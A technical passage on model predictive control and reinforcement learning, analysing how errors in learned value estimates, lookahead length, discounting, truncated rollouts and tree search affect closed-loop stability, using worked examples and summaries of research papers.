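| Estimate K | Next state | Actual cost of the policy | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.333x | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.952x | 22.6x² | 433% |
| 2 | 0.667x | 5.00x² | 18% |
| 4 | 0.4x | 4.238x² | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.182x | 4.45x² | 5% |
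| 100 | 0.020x | 4.92x² | 16% |

An estimate of 2 is less than half the true value, yet the resulting policy's cost is only 18 per cent above the optimum. With an estimate of 1.1, the policy barely converges. For an estimate K, the next state is 2x/(1 + K), which is closer to the target than x only if K is above 1. Bertsekas defines the region of stability as a set of functions, and here that region is K > 1. At K = 1 the curve F has slope 1, so its tangent is parallel to the diagonal and never meets it, and the Newton step has no solution.

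Longer lookahead changes where the Newton step starts. *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* (Bertsekas, 2022) shows that planning ℓ steps ahead is the same as applying ℓ − 1 value iterations to the estimate and then planning one step ahead. Each value iteration replaces K with F(K). From K = 0.5, one iteration gives 2.33, so two-step lookahead multiplies the state by 0.6 at each step, which drives it to zero.

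Two steps are enough for every K above 0, because F(K) is then above 1. Three steps are enough for negative estimates down to −0.2, and a network can produce negative estimates unless its design rules them out. But F has a second fixed point at 2 − √5 ≈ −0.236, and no length of lookahead gives a stable policy for estimates at or below it. Bertsekas's result that a long enough lookahead always stabilises such a system assumes that K is at least zero.

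Since the later lookahead steps only improve the starting point, Bertsekas argues that a planner can simplify them, for example by replacing random disturbances with typical values, as long as it carries out the first step accurately.

Bertsekas goes further and calls the Newton step the main determinant of the policy's quality, with training secondary. This is persuasive only for estimates from which Newton's method converges, and he names an estimate outside the region of convergence as the typical cause of failure. If the network is too small to represent a good enough estimate, more data will not help, and the engineer needs a larger network or a longer lookahead.

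### Estimates that are too low and too high

In the running example, only low estimates destabilise the loop. A low estimate understates the cost of future deviations, so the planner applies too little control now. A high estimate makes it apply too much, but at most this sends the state almost to zero in one step. The cost of that policy is 5x², 18 per cent above the optimum.

It would be convenient if high estimates were always safe, but two dimensions are enough to break the rule. Let the state consist of a position x₁ and a speed x₂. The next position is x₁ + x₂, the next speed is x₂ + u, and the stage cost is x₁² + x₂² + u². The optimal value function is about

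J*(x) = 2.947x₁² + 4.738x₁x₂ + 4.613x₂².

Adding M(x₁ − 0.5x₂)² for some positive M gives a new estimate that is nowhere below J*. If M is very large, the one-step planner has to choose u = 2x₁ + x₂, which puts the next state on the line x₁ = 0.5x₂. On that line the speed is twice the position, so the next position is x₁ + 2x₁ = 3x₁. The control makes the next speed twice the next position, so the state triples at every step.

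Any M above 4.74 makes the loop unstable, so the added term does not have to be large. With M = 10, the state eventually grows by 36 per cent per step. With a second step of lookahead, the state converges even as M grows without bound, shrinking on average to about 0.17 of its size at each step. The first control no longer has to put the state on the line, because the second one can do that in the plan.

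The error is harmful here because the estimate heavily penalises deviations in one direction, and the only way to avoid them in a single step is to speed up in another. Bertsekas notes that the region of stability is harder to characterise in several dimensions, although longer lookahead still generally enlarges it.

### Turning an estimate into a certified region

Some high estimates are safe in any number of dimensions. Bertsekas gives a sufficient condition for a stable lookahead policy, namely that at every state x

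J̃(x) ≥ minimum over permitted u of [ g(x, u) + J̃(f(x, u)) ].

This is the classical condition on a terminal cost, required at every state instead of only in a terminal set.

The two-dimensional estimate above fails this test. At position 1 and speed 2 the added term is zero, so the estimate has its correct value, 30.9. With a very large M, the planner applies u = 4 and moves to position 3 and speed 6. The stage cost is 21 and the estimate at the new state is 278, so the right-hand side is 299.

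The condition is not necessary. In the running example without the control limit, it holds for K ≥ 4.236, while the loop is stable for every K above 1. An estimate that fails the condition may still give a good controller, but the engineer then needs another proof.

A trained network will rarely pass at every state. Suppose it passes at every state in a bounded sublevel set S of J̃, that S lies within the state limits, and that J̃ is continuous, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the one-step planner also respects the state limits, J̃ is a Lyapunov function on S, and S is a certified region.

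The running example with |u| ≤ 1 shows how the scale of the estimate changes this region. For J̃(x) = Kx² with K ≥ 4.236, the condition holds up to

|x| = (2K + √(K² − 4K − 1)) / (3K + 1).

This is 0.618 for the exact coefficient, 0.893 for K = 10 and 0.990 for K = 100. The envelope is |x| < 1 in all three cases. A larger estimate makes more of the envelope easy to certify, but it also causes the 5 and 16 per cent losses in the table above.

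### Discounting

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* slightly below 1. This keeps long sums of costs finite, but a finite sum then no longer implies convergence, so Bertsekas warns that his definition of stability may lose its meaning when costs are discounted.

In the running example without the control limit, adding a discount factor γ makes the next state 2x/(1 + γK), so the loop is stable only if γK is above 1. The optimal discounted value function satisfies K = 1 + 4γK/(1 + γK). At the boundary, where γK = 1, this gives K = 3 and γ = 1/3, so the optimal discounted policy is stable only for a discount factor above 1/3. At γ = 0.3 the policy multiplies the state by 1.08 at every step, even though its value function is exact. This growth can be optimal because the discount shrinks future costs faster than they grow.

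The usual discount factors are much closer to 1, and at γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.386, almost the same as without a discount. A general test follows from rearranging the discounted Bellman equation for an optimal value function V:

V(next state) − V(x) = [ (1 − γ)V(x) − g(x, u) ] / γ.

V falls only where the stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). At γ = 0.99, V(x) must therefore be less than 100 times the current stage cost. A task with a small cost now and large costs much later can violate this condition.

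Discounting also hides the edge of the recoverable set. With |u| ≤ 1, full control at x = 1 holds the state there at a cost of 2 per step. The undiscounted total is infinite, but the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 200, so a network trained on discounted values would learn a finite number for a state that can never reach the target.

### An estimate that is right only near the target

Suppose a network has learned the correct value, 4.236x², for |x| ≤ 0.5 but, for lack of data, outputs the constant 1.059 everywhere else. The control limit is |u| ≤ 1.

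From x = 0.6, one-step lookahead compares the optimal control with no control. The optimal control, −0.971, moves the state to 0.229 and gives a total of 1.525. Applying no control moves the state to 1.2, where the network still gives a value of 1.059, and the total is 1.419. The planner picks the lower total and applies no control, so the state leaves the recoverable set in one step. The optimal control has the lower total only when |x| < 0.572, so this is the edge of the envelope.

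With two steps of lookahead, the envelope reaches 0.772, and the controller fails differently beyond it. From x = 0.8, the best plan is to apply −0.8, which holds the state at 0.8, and then apply no control. This plan has a cost of 2.98, compared with 3.06 for applying full control immediately. After the first step the state is still 0.8, so the planner makes the same plan again and never reaches the step with no control. The state stays in the recoverable set but never converges, so a monitor that checks only for growing states would miss this failure.

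With three steps of lookahead, returning to the target scores better than drifting onto the plateau. The planner applies −1.618x, clamped to the limit, and converges from every recoverable state.

| Steps of lookahead | Envelope with the flat estimate | Recoverable states beyond it | Envelope if the last state must lie within 0.5 of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.572 | double and escape | up to 0.75 |
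| 2 | up to 0.772 | stay in place | up to 0.875 |
| 3 | up to 1 | none | up to 0.938 |

The last column shows a different remedy for the same network, a terminal set that contains only the states where the estimate is accurate. With short lookahead, this set enlarges the envelope by ruling out plans that end on the plateau. With three steps, it only excludes states from which the planner would have succeeded anyway, but it still allows the planner to raise an alarm when it has no valid plan.

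Scaling does not help here as it did with the quadratic estimate. If the designer multiplies the flat function by a very large number, one-step lookahead converges only from states with |x| ≤ 0.75. From any state further out, every permitted control leads to the plateau, where all states have the same estimate.

### What a bound on performance leaves out

Reinforcement learning has its own way to measure how much error a planner can absorb. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) considers planners that maximise discounted reward. If the learned value is within ε of the optimal value at every state, the loss from one-step lookahead is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), a classical result. For a horizon of H steps, the paper's Lemma 2 gives the bound

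2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ).

At γ = 0.99 this falls from 198ε for one step to 2.2ε for 64 steps.

The formula gives too small a bound for a planner that replans at every step, because its denominator applies to a controller that carries out all H steps before planning again. For MPC, the value-iteration argument gives a safer bound. After H − 1 value iterations the error is at most γᴴ⁻¹ε, and applying the one-step result to that error gives 2γᴴε/(1 − γ), which is 105ε at H = 64.

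A small counterexample shows the difference. Let γ = 0.9, H = 2 and ε = 1. From state s, the planner can move without penalty to a terminal state G or to a state D, or stay at s for a penalty of 1.6. D leads to G. The optimal value of every state is zero, but the estimate is +1 at D and −1 at s and G. The best two-step plan is to stay now and go to D next, with a value of −1.6 + 0.81 = −0.79, against −0.81 for leaving at once. The planner makes the same choice at every step, so it stays at s forever and loses 16, while Lemma 2 allows a loss of only 8.5. The same mechanism kept the state at 0.8 in the flat example.

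Even the safer bound does not prove stability. In the running example with γ = 0.3, the error and the bound can both be zero while the state still grows by 8 per cent at each step. Raising γ towards 1 to avoid this makes the bound grow to infinity.

A small error can also prevent convergence near the target, where the stage costs are smaller still. Suppose an estimate is zero for |x| ≤ 0.1 and 4.236x² elsewhere, so its largest error is 0.042. Without a discount, one-step lookahead brings every recoverable state other than zero to 0.1 or −0.1 and keeps it there, because moving closer to zero would take more control effort without lowering the estimate. A proof for such a controller could show at most that the state ends up close to the target.

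The experiments in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* support the qualitative claim that lookahead absorbs error. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to stand up from the floor, a planner with a short horizon and no learned value function quickly got it to sit up but not to stand. Adding a value function learned from 96 seconds of simulated experience made the humanoid stand consistently. A 64-step planner could get the humanoid up using only the learned value of the last planned state, with no rewards along the way, whereas acting greedily on the same value function gave poor results. When the researchers enlarged the humanoid's head without retraining the value function, longer horizons reduced the resulting loss in performance. None of these tests identifies the starting states from which the humanoid can stand up.

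### Networks as terminal costs

In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) trained a network to approximate the undiscounted value function under hard constraints. In each round, they sampled states, solved a short planning problem from each state using the current network as the terminal cost, and fitted the network to the resulting costs. An extra loss term pushed the value at the target to zero. They avoided a discount because the stability results for MPC assume none, and they say it is unclear whether those results would hold with one.

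On a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in one swing, planners with horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps had costs of 4.57, 4.50 and 4.41. The learned value function was already good enough for a single step, and extending the horizon to 20 steps lowered the cost by less than 4 per cent. In simulations of an industrial arm, longer horizons also helped when the network was trained directly on near-exact values. Jordana and colleagues conclude that the network's limited capacity caused the remaining error. According to Bertsekas, more data would not help in that case.

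They then ran the method on the real arm, a KUKA iiwa, which had to reach two positions in turn with a rod between them. The horizon was half a second. Without the learned terminal cost, the arm tried to pass under the rod and got stuck. With it, the arm went over the rod, even though this raised the cost at first.

When the experimenters turned the rod to angles outside the training data, the arm still avoided collisions but sometimes got stuck again. A bad estimate could keep the controller from converging, but the constraints in the planned steps still kept it within its limits. This protection depends on the solver finding a valid plan in time. In one test the solver stopped early and slightly violated the distance constraints, and only the safety margin around the arm prevented contact.

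The method also assumes that the designer can describe the set of states where the true value is finite. Jordana and colleagues state that this set is the whole state space if only the control is limited. This holds for their pendulum, which can swing up from any position, but not for the running example, where the value is infinite wherever |x| ≥ 1. For an unstable system with weak motors, finding this set may be as hard as solving the original problem.

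Accuracy matters less if the terminal cost only has to be a Lyapunov function. In *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) start from recorded steps of an existing controller that works but may be far from optimal. They train a network V to decrease along those steps and learn the level of V that marks the edge of the safe region. A one-step planner uses αV as its terminal cost, and a search over α picks the scale that gives the best decrease in V. The planner produces new data from slightly beyond the old region, and the cycle repeats.

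The factor α has the same role as K in the running example. If V falls by a fixed fraction at each step under some controller, it may still fall by less than the stage cost, and scaling V up makes the decrease large enough. Mittal and colleagues prove that for a large enough α the planner is stable on a region at least as large as the one that V certifies. The scaled function is then at least as large as the optimal cost throughout that region. Very large values of α make the optimisation numerically difficult, which limits α in practice.

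The experiments compared the one-step planner with its demonstrators, which planned four steps ahead for a pendulum and five for a car that cannot move sideways. A run counted as "stable" if it ended near the target, and as "safe" if it also stayed within the state limits.

| Controller | Pendulum, stable | Car, stable | Car, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 36.00% | 81.33% | 73.33% |
| One-step planner with learned V | 35.33% | 86.00% | 72.67% |
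| Best result of any reinforcement learning baseline | 29.99% | 15.17% | 0.83% |

The low figures for the pendulum mostly reflect the task, because the motor cannot recover the pendulum once it leans more than 60 degrees, and Mittal and colleagues consider the demonstrator optimal on this task. On the car, the learned terminal cost replaced four steps of planning and brought more starts to the target, but the number of safe runs did not rise. The planner treats state limits as penalties, so it can reach the target by a route that violates one.

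The theorem assumes a formally verified V, but in these experiments V was tested only on sampled states. For the car, with a perfect model, the share of test points that passed the decrease condition rose from 92.2 to 94.9 per cent over three rounds, while 3.9 per cent still failed. These figures therefore estimate the envelope from samples and do not certify it. Mittal and colleagues recommend formal verification for real applications but consider it an open problem for large systems.

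*Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) requires the plan to end where the network is reliable, which neither of the previous designs does. The network V supplies both the terminal cost and the terminal set V(x) ≤ c. The training loss penalises values above c at states known to be safe and values below c at unsafe ones. It also penalises violations of the discounted form of the sufficient condition above. Only the last planned state has to lie in the terminal set, so earlier states can leave it and supply data from new safe areas. Retraining on this data after each run can enlarge the set.

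They tested it on a simulated car driving around an obstacle, with a horizon of 15 steps. The cost fell from 5.51 for the first recorded run to 4.09, 3.36, 2.99 and 2.88 over four rounds. An earlier method, which made each plan end exactly at a state stored from a previous run, reached a cost of 3.02. That requirement turns planning into a search over discrete choices, and computing took 96 to 398 seconds per run. With the network, it took 1.8 to 2.7 seconds, excluding training.

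The proofs assume that the conditions on V hold, up to a bounded error, and that the certified set grows from round to round. The experiments checked the conditions only at sampled states. There is also a gap in the proof of stability. With J as the planner's discounted cost from the current state, and leaving out the small error terms, the shifted-plan argument gives

J(x) ≥ g(x, u) + γJ(next state).

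Hashimoto and colleagues drop the γ before the last term and conclude that J falls at every step. With the γ included, J can rise, as it does in the running example at γ = 0.3. The argument holds for γ = 1, but the experiments used γ = 0.8. For J to fall at every step in a discounted design, the stage cost would also have to exceed (1 − γ)J(x), which would need a separate check.

### Values learned alongside the planner

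All these methods fit the terminal cost to a known model or a working controller. TD-MPC2, a widely used planner from reinforcement learning, instead learns its model, value function and a fast policy network together from its own experience. It maximises reward, so overestimating value corresponds to underestimating cost, which is the kind of error that destabilises the running example.

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2 keeps overestimating values during training. The overestimation gets worse with the number of controls, for example when a simulated humanoid with hands has to run, and the planner learned no good policy for many such tasks. On other tasks it performs well despite the same bias. The paper explains this with a bound in the style of *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, under which planning performance converges as the value error does if the model and the search are good enough.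 As a remedy, the paper proposes constraining the learned policy.

Value networks can also underestimate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value networks on the actions of a stronger planner, BMPC, in a task where a simulated dog runs. Networks trained without planning gave values that were far too low and nearly the same for every episode, which suggests that their training data had not included such good actions. Networks trained with planning also gave values that were too low, but by much less, and they were fairly accurate for weaker episodes. Planning tries many random control sequences besides those that the policy network proposes, so it can reach actions whose value the value network underestimates.

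The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and actions. An estimate can be too high for the actions the learner favours and too low for better ones it has rarely tried. The near-constant estimates resemble the plateau in the flat example, where only the costs within the planner's horizon distinguished good states from bad ones.

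## Truncated rollouts with a base policy

A planner can rely less on a learned estimate if it simulates a base policy after its ℓ optimised steps. Full rollout follows the base policy to the target, while truncated rollout stops after m steps and uses an estimate J̃ for the rest.

### Simulating the base policy to the end

Let J_μ(x) be the total cost of following the base policy μ from x. It equals the cost of one step plus the total cost from the next state:

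J_μ(x) = g(x, μ(x)) + J_μ(f(x, μ(x))).

A planner with J_μ as its terminal cost can choose μ(x) or any better control, so the lowest total cost it finds is at most J_μ(x). This inequality is Bertsekas's sufficient condition for a stable lookahead policy, and it holds wherever J_μ is finite. Bertsekas concludes that full rollout with a stable base policy is stable for every lookahead length. The rollout policy's cost is also at most J_μ(x), the base policy's cost.

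In the running example without the control limit, the base policy u = −1.5x halves the state at each step and has a total cost of 4.333x², 2.3 per cent above the optimum. One-step lookahead with 4.333x² as the terminal cost reduces the excess to 0.007 per cent.

With the limit restored, rollout can also enlarge the envelope. The policy u = −tanh(1.618x) converges only from |x| < 0.895. One optimised step can bring any state with |x| < 0.948 into that interval, and two steps can do so for |x| < 0.974. From states further out, every option has infinite simulated cost, so the planner cannot rank them.

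A better base policy does not always give a better rollout policy. Chang (2021), in *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes*, points out that no known result guarantees this, and a small example shows that no such guarantee can hold in general. From state s, moving to A or B costs nothing. The exits from A cost 5 or 10, and those from B cost 1 or 6. Two base policies both move from s to A, and both would take the exit costing 6 from B. At A, the first takes the exit costing 5 and the second takes the one costing 10, so the first is at least as good from every state. Rollout with the first policy estimates a cost of 5 through A and 6 through B, so it moves to A and has a total cost of 5. Rollout with the second estimates 10 through A and 6 through B, so it moves to B, where one-step lookahead finds the exit costing 1, for a total cost of 1.

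### Stopping after m steps

Without an estimate at the end, the terminal cost is J_m(x), the cost of m steps of the base policy. Moving one step along the base policy removes the first stage cost and adds a new one at the far end:

J_m(next state) = J_m(x) − (first stage cost) + (stage cost after m steps).

The last term breaks the stability proof. It shrinks as m grows if the base policy is stable. For u = −1.5x, it falls by three quarters with each extra step.

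The proof holds again if the terminal cost estimate J̃ is high enough. If the cost of one step of the base policy plus J̃ at the next state never exceeds J̃ at the current state, the truncated rollout satisfies the sufficient condition for every m. In the running example without the control limit, J̃(x) = Kx² meets this requirement when K ≥ 4.333.

Many lower estimates also work, and for linear systems with quadratic costs Bertsekas gives the exact condition. Each simulated step of u = −1.5x replaces K with G(K) = 3.25 + K/4. Each optimised step after the first replaces K with F(K) = 1 + 4K/(1 + K). The planner is stable exactly when

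F^{ℓ−1}(G^m(K))

lies in the region of stability, which here means above 1. The superscripts count repetitions.

With K = 0 and ℓ = 1, a single rollout step raises the estimate to 3.25. The state then shrinks to 0.47 of its size at each step, and the cost is only 1.2 per cent above the optimum. If the planner uses the extra step for lookahead instead, the estimate becomes F(0) = 1 and the state never moves.

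The difference is larger for negative estimates. No length of lookahead stabilises the loop when K is at or below −0.236, but one rollout step is enough for every K above −9, and two are enough for every K above −49. G is a straight line with slope 1/4, so repeated rollout steps bring any estimate towards the base policy's cost of 4.333.

A long rollout is less useful when the base policy is poor. The sluggish policy u = −1.05x removes only 5 per cent of the distance per step and costs 21.6x². With one-step lookahead and a zero estimate at the end, the results are:

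| Simulated steps m | Effective estimate | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unstable |
| 1 | 2.10 | 15% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.71 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 7.7% |
| No truncation | 21.6 | 11% |

Two steps work best because the truncated sum happens to be close to the optimal 4.236. Bertsekas reports that computational experiments also suggest a threshold beyond which increasing m may do harm. The threshold depends on the problem and on J̃, and he knows of no analysis that predicts it.

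The base policy can come from the estimate, as in Tesauro's backgammon program, which simulated games with its own one-step lookahead player. Bertsekas calls a full rollout of this kind a double Newton step and considers it much more powerful than two-step lookahead. In the running example this is true only for estimates above 2. From K = 3, the double step is 0.007 per cent above the optimum and two-step lookahead is 0.05 per cent above. At K = 2 the two methods have exactly the same cost. At K = 1.1 the base policy barely converges, and the double step is 11 per cent above the optimum, while two-step lookahead is 1.8 per cent above.

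### Why a fixed policy helps with a flat estimate

The flat estimate from the earlier example is correct at states within 0.5 of the target and equals 1.059 everywhere else. Suppose |u| ≤ 1 and the planner optimises one step, then simulates the base policy u = −1.5x, clamped to that limit.

| Total steps | Envelope, all steps optimised | Envelope, one step optimised and the rest simulated |
|---|---|---|
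| 1 | up to 0.572 | up to 0.572 |
| 2 | up to 0.772 | up to 0.873 |
| 3 | up to 1 | up to 1 |

From x = 0.8, two-step lookahead stays in place because a plan that ends with no control reaches the plateau at a cost of only 2.98. In the rollout, the base policy applies full control in the second step, which raises the plan's cost to 3.98. The planner therefore brings the state back immediately, at a cost of 3.19.

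Optimisation compares many possible end states and favours those where the estimate is too low, whereas a fixed policy leads to a single end state, whatever the estimate there. The estimate at that state can still be wrong, as it is here when the simulated step from 0.8 ends at 0.6, on the plateau. But replacing an optimised step with a simulated one can never lower the predicted cost from a state, which helps in the running example because low estimates are the dangerous ones. Between 0.873 and 1, the error still makes the planner hold the state in place.

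### Does the base policy have to be stable?

Bertsekas requires a stable base policy for full rollout because an unstable one has infinite cost. A truncated simulation has a finite cost either way, so an unstable base policy might still be useful.

In the running example without the control limit, the planner can be stable even though the base policy is not. The base policy u = 0 lets the state double at each step. Each simulated step replaces the estimate K with 1 + 4K, so an estimate of zero becomes 1, then 5, then 21. The planner is stable with two or more simulated steps. The estimate becomes far too high, but in one dimension this error adds at most 18 per cent to the cost.

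The same reasoning fails for the earlier system with a position x₁ and a speed x₂, where the control changes the speed. A natural first attempt at a controller is u = −x₁, which pushes against the position and ignores the speed. Like a spring without a damper it oscillates, and in this system the oscillations grow by 41 per cent per step. With this base policy, one-step lookahead and no estimate at the end, the state eventually changes by the following factor per step:

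| Simulated steps m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.12 |

A factor above 1 means the planner is unstable. An engineer who tested m = 2 and m = 3, then added a step for safety, would therefore make a working controller unstable.

At m = 4 the terminal cost is 21x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 24x₂². It exceeds the optimal cost everywhere except at the target, so underestimation does not cause the instability. The negative middle term lowers the cost of states whose position and velocity have the same sign, and these states are moving away from the target. The coefficient of this term changes sign with m as the simulated oscillation reverses direction, which is why the controller is stable for some values of m and unstable for others.

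Optimising a second step makes the planner with m = 4 stable again, and so does using a better base policy, such as u = −0.5x₁ − x₂. This policy also opposes the velocity and is stable on its own, and one-step lookahead with it is stable for every m ≥ 1.

### Tails in predictive control

Control engineers developed the same design separately. In *A stabilizing model-based predictive control algorithm for nonlinear systems*, Magni and colleagues (2001) optimise only the first few control moves and compute the later ones with a linear control law. A penalty on the final state approximates that law's remaining cost. They aimed to enlarge the region in which the linear law is stable while keeping the computation feasible, and illustrated the method on a highly nonlinear chemical reactor.

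Köhler and Allgöwer note that this earlier proof simply assumes that the stage cost at the end of the simulated tail is below the current one. They replace the assumption with a condition that engineers can check in advance. Near the target, the base policy must respect the limits, and its stage cost after k steps must be at most Cρᵏ times the lowest possible stage cost at the start, with C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. If this holds everywhere, the planner is stable when

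C² × ρᵐ/(1 − ρᵐ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)/C)^ℓ < 1.

For u = −1.5x in the running example without the control limit, C is 3.25 and ρ is 0.25. The condition certifies one optimised step followed by two simulated steps. With only one simulated step, it requires five optimised steps, although one is enough. With no simulated steps, the sharper formula for planners without terminal conditions required six.

A simulated step shrinks this bound at least as much as an optimised one. For the four water tanks, C is 6.9 and ρ is 0.93, so a simulated step shrinks it by at least 7 per cent and an optimised step by about 1 per cent. Köhler and Allgöwer guarantee stability for the tanks with ℓ = 5 optimised steps and m = 25 simulated ones. An earlier analysis without a simulated tail needed at least 132 optimised steps, even with an extra weight in the cost and 20 controls applied before each new plan. The tanks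 have two inflows to control, so the optimiser has 10 variables to choose instead of at least 264. Near the target, even ℓ = 1 with m = 8 is stable, but possibly only in a small region.

The tail also enforces the limits, because the plan's cost becomes infinite if any simulated state or control breaks one. It therefore serves much of the purpose of a terminal set. Köhler and colleagues point out that nobody has to redesign a terminal set or cost when the target moves during operation, provided that a locally stabilising controller is known.

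More simulated steps improve the stability guarantee, but beyond a certain point only more optimised steps can enlarge the guaranteed region or improve the cost bound. The base policy is assumed to work only near the target, so the optimised steps have to bring the state there.

The actual envelope can be larger than such a guarantee. With the tanh policy as base and no cost estimate at the end of the simulation, one-step lookahead converges from every |x| < 1 for every finite m, whereas full rollout converges only up to |x| = 0.948. The truncated costs are finite and still higher for states further from the target, so the planner can rank even states from which the base policy would fail. If the state also has to stay within |x| ≤ 2, a longer simulation detects more of these failures. The planner then loses the starting states from which it relied on passing through states where the base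 policy fails, and the envelope shrinks back towards 0.948.

### When simulation can replace lookahead

Bertsekas gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether rollout can substitute for lookahead while using less computation. For a fixed amount of computation, he expects a balance of lookahead length ℓ and rollout length m to do better than the largest feasible ℓ with no rollout, but he says this is difficult to establish conclusively.

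The saving is largest when each step offers many choices. With ten choices per step, three steps of lookahead produce 1,000 end states. A fourth optimised step increases this to 10,000, whereas one more simulated step adds only 1,000 evaluations of the base policy. In backgammon the dice widen the tree further, and rollout was essential to Tesauro's program. The published version of AlphaZero omits truncated rollout because its search is already long and efficient. The difference is smaller for continuous controls because optimised and simulated steps add similar numbers of model evaluations, but simulated steps need not add variables to the optimisation.

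The figures for the water tanks compare the horizons that different proofs require. They do not compare envelopes or costs at equal computing time, so they do not measure the practical trade-off between ℓ and m.

The choice between optimising an extra step and simulating it with the base policy also depends on whether the estimate or the base policy is worse. In the running example without the control limit, one-step lookahead with K = 4 is 0.05 per cent above the optimum. Optimising a second step reduces this to 0.001 per cent, while simulating one with the sluggish policy u = −1.05x raises it to 1 per cent.

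## Tree search: depth, pruning and sampled actions

In the running example, the planners so far could apply any control between −1 and 1 and looked equally far ahead along every plan. A tree search considers only a finite set of controls, called *actions*. It explores some branches further than others and prunes, or abandons, the rest. Monte Carlo tree search also uses random sampling. These shortcuts make a long lookahead computationally feasible, but each can change the envelope.

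### A finite set of actions

Suppose the running example allows only controls that are multiples of a spacing h. With h = 0.5, the actions are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Because −1 and 1 are still available, the planner can bring the state back from any |x| < 1, but it has difficulty near the target.

If |x| ≤ h/2, then 2x lies between −h and h, and one of the actions −h, 0 and h puts the next state within h/2 of zero again. A planner can therefore hold the state between −h/2 and h/2, but generally not in a smaller interval. Each step doubles the state and adds a multiple of h, so after n steps the state is 2ⁿx₀ plus some multiple of h. For almost every start x₀, the distance from 2ⁿx₀ to the nearest multiple of h comes arbitrarily close to h/2 again and again. With h = 0.5 and a start at 0.3, the state cycles through 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. A few starts are exceptions, such as 0.75, from which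 the state can go to 0.5 and then exactly to zero.

Almost every starting state therefore has an infinite total cost. The designer can make the interval the target and assign zero cost inside it, or switch to a linear controller near zero. A badly chosen grid can also shrink the recoverable set. With h = 0.3, the largest action is 0.9, so the recoverable set is only |x| < 0.9.

### Expanding the cheapest leaf

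*Optimistic planning* is a tree search from artificial intelligence research that originally maximised discounted rewards. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic planning for the near-optimal control of nonlinear switched discrete-time systems*, adapted it to minimise costs such as x² + u², with or without a discount. Their algorithm, OPmin, works as follows:

1. Start with a tree that contains only the current state.
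2. Find the leaf (a node without children) whose path has the lowest cost so far, and expand it by adding one child for each action.
3. Repeat step 2 until the budget of expansions runs out.
4. Find the greatest depth at which a leaf was expanded, and take the first leaf expanded there. Apply the first action on its path, then plan again from the new state.

Stage costs are never negative, so the cost of a path is a lower bound on the cost of every continuation. When OPmin first expands a leaf at a given depth, no other path of that length has a lower cost than the path to that leaf. The path it returns is therefore exactly optimal for its length, even if the search has left most of the tree unexplored.

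Take the running example with the actions −1, 0 and 1, starting from x = 0.75.

| Expansion | Actions on the path | Cost so far | State reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.56 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −1, then 0 | 1.81 | 1 |

With a budget of four expansions, the planner applies action 0 and the state leaves the recoverable set. The fifth expansion is the first at depth two, and its path begins with the right action, −1. Seven expansions per decision are enough to bring the state from 0.75 through 0.5 to zero.

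The search soon becomes very narrow. Once it finds the path to zero, staying there adds no cost, so almost every further expansion extends that path by one step. The search reaches depth 20 within 27 expansions, while the complete tree to that depth has more than five billion nodes.

### How much depth a guarantee requires

The stability theorem for OPmin assumes that the planner can reach the target at a reasonable cost and that the cost reveals how far away the target is. Let σ(x) measure the distance from the target. In the simplest version, every stage cost at x is at least aσ(x), and the least total cost from x is at most bσ(x), for every state x. Let c = a/b. Without a discount, the closed loop converges exponentially from every start if each search reaches a horizon d with

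(1 − c)ᵈ < c²,

where a horizon d means a plan of d + 1 steps. The search may go deeper from some states than from others, as long as it always reaches this minimum.

If the bounds are not proportional to σ(x), the theorem gives a weaker guarantee. For any bounded set of starting states and any tolerance, a deep enough search with a discount factor close enough to 1 brings the state within that tolerance of the target.

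To guarantee a horizon d with M actions, OPmin may need (Mᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(M − 1) expansions, because in the worst case it explores the tree evenly. Granzotto and colleagues give the example of a system whose two states change by u and u³ at each step. Near zero, u³ is negligible, so the input cannot control the second state in a linearised model, which rules out deriving the usual quadratic terminal cost. The planner switches between three fixed feedback rules, so M = 3. For this system a = 1 and b = 14, which requires d = 72 and a budget of (3⁷³ − 1)/2 expansions, or about 3 × 10³⁴.

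The simulations used budgets between 30 and 3,000. They measured the total cost over 200 steps:

| Start | Upper bound on the optimal cost (14σ) | Budget 30 | Budget 300 | Budget 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1.5) | 35 | 314 | 28 | 22 |
| (10, −15) | 14,210 | 14,180 | 2,802 | 2,615 |
| (10, 15) | 14,210 | 199,015 | 13,757 | 12,609 |
| (−15, −10) | 47,390 | 128,184,477 | 46,875 | 42,952 |

From (−15, −10), a budget of 30 gives an average cost of about 640,000 per step. The first step can cost at most 6,760, so the state must have moved far from the target. A budget of 300 avoids this, although it is far below the theoretical requirement. Four starting states are too few to locate the edge of the envelope for a given budget.

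The theorem does not locate that edge either. It assumes a finite cost from every state, which excludes the running example with |u| ≤ 1 and any other system with unrecoverable states.

### Searching over modes instead of controls

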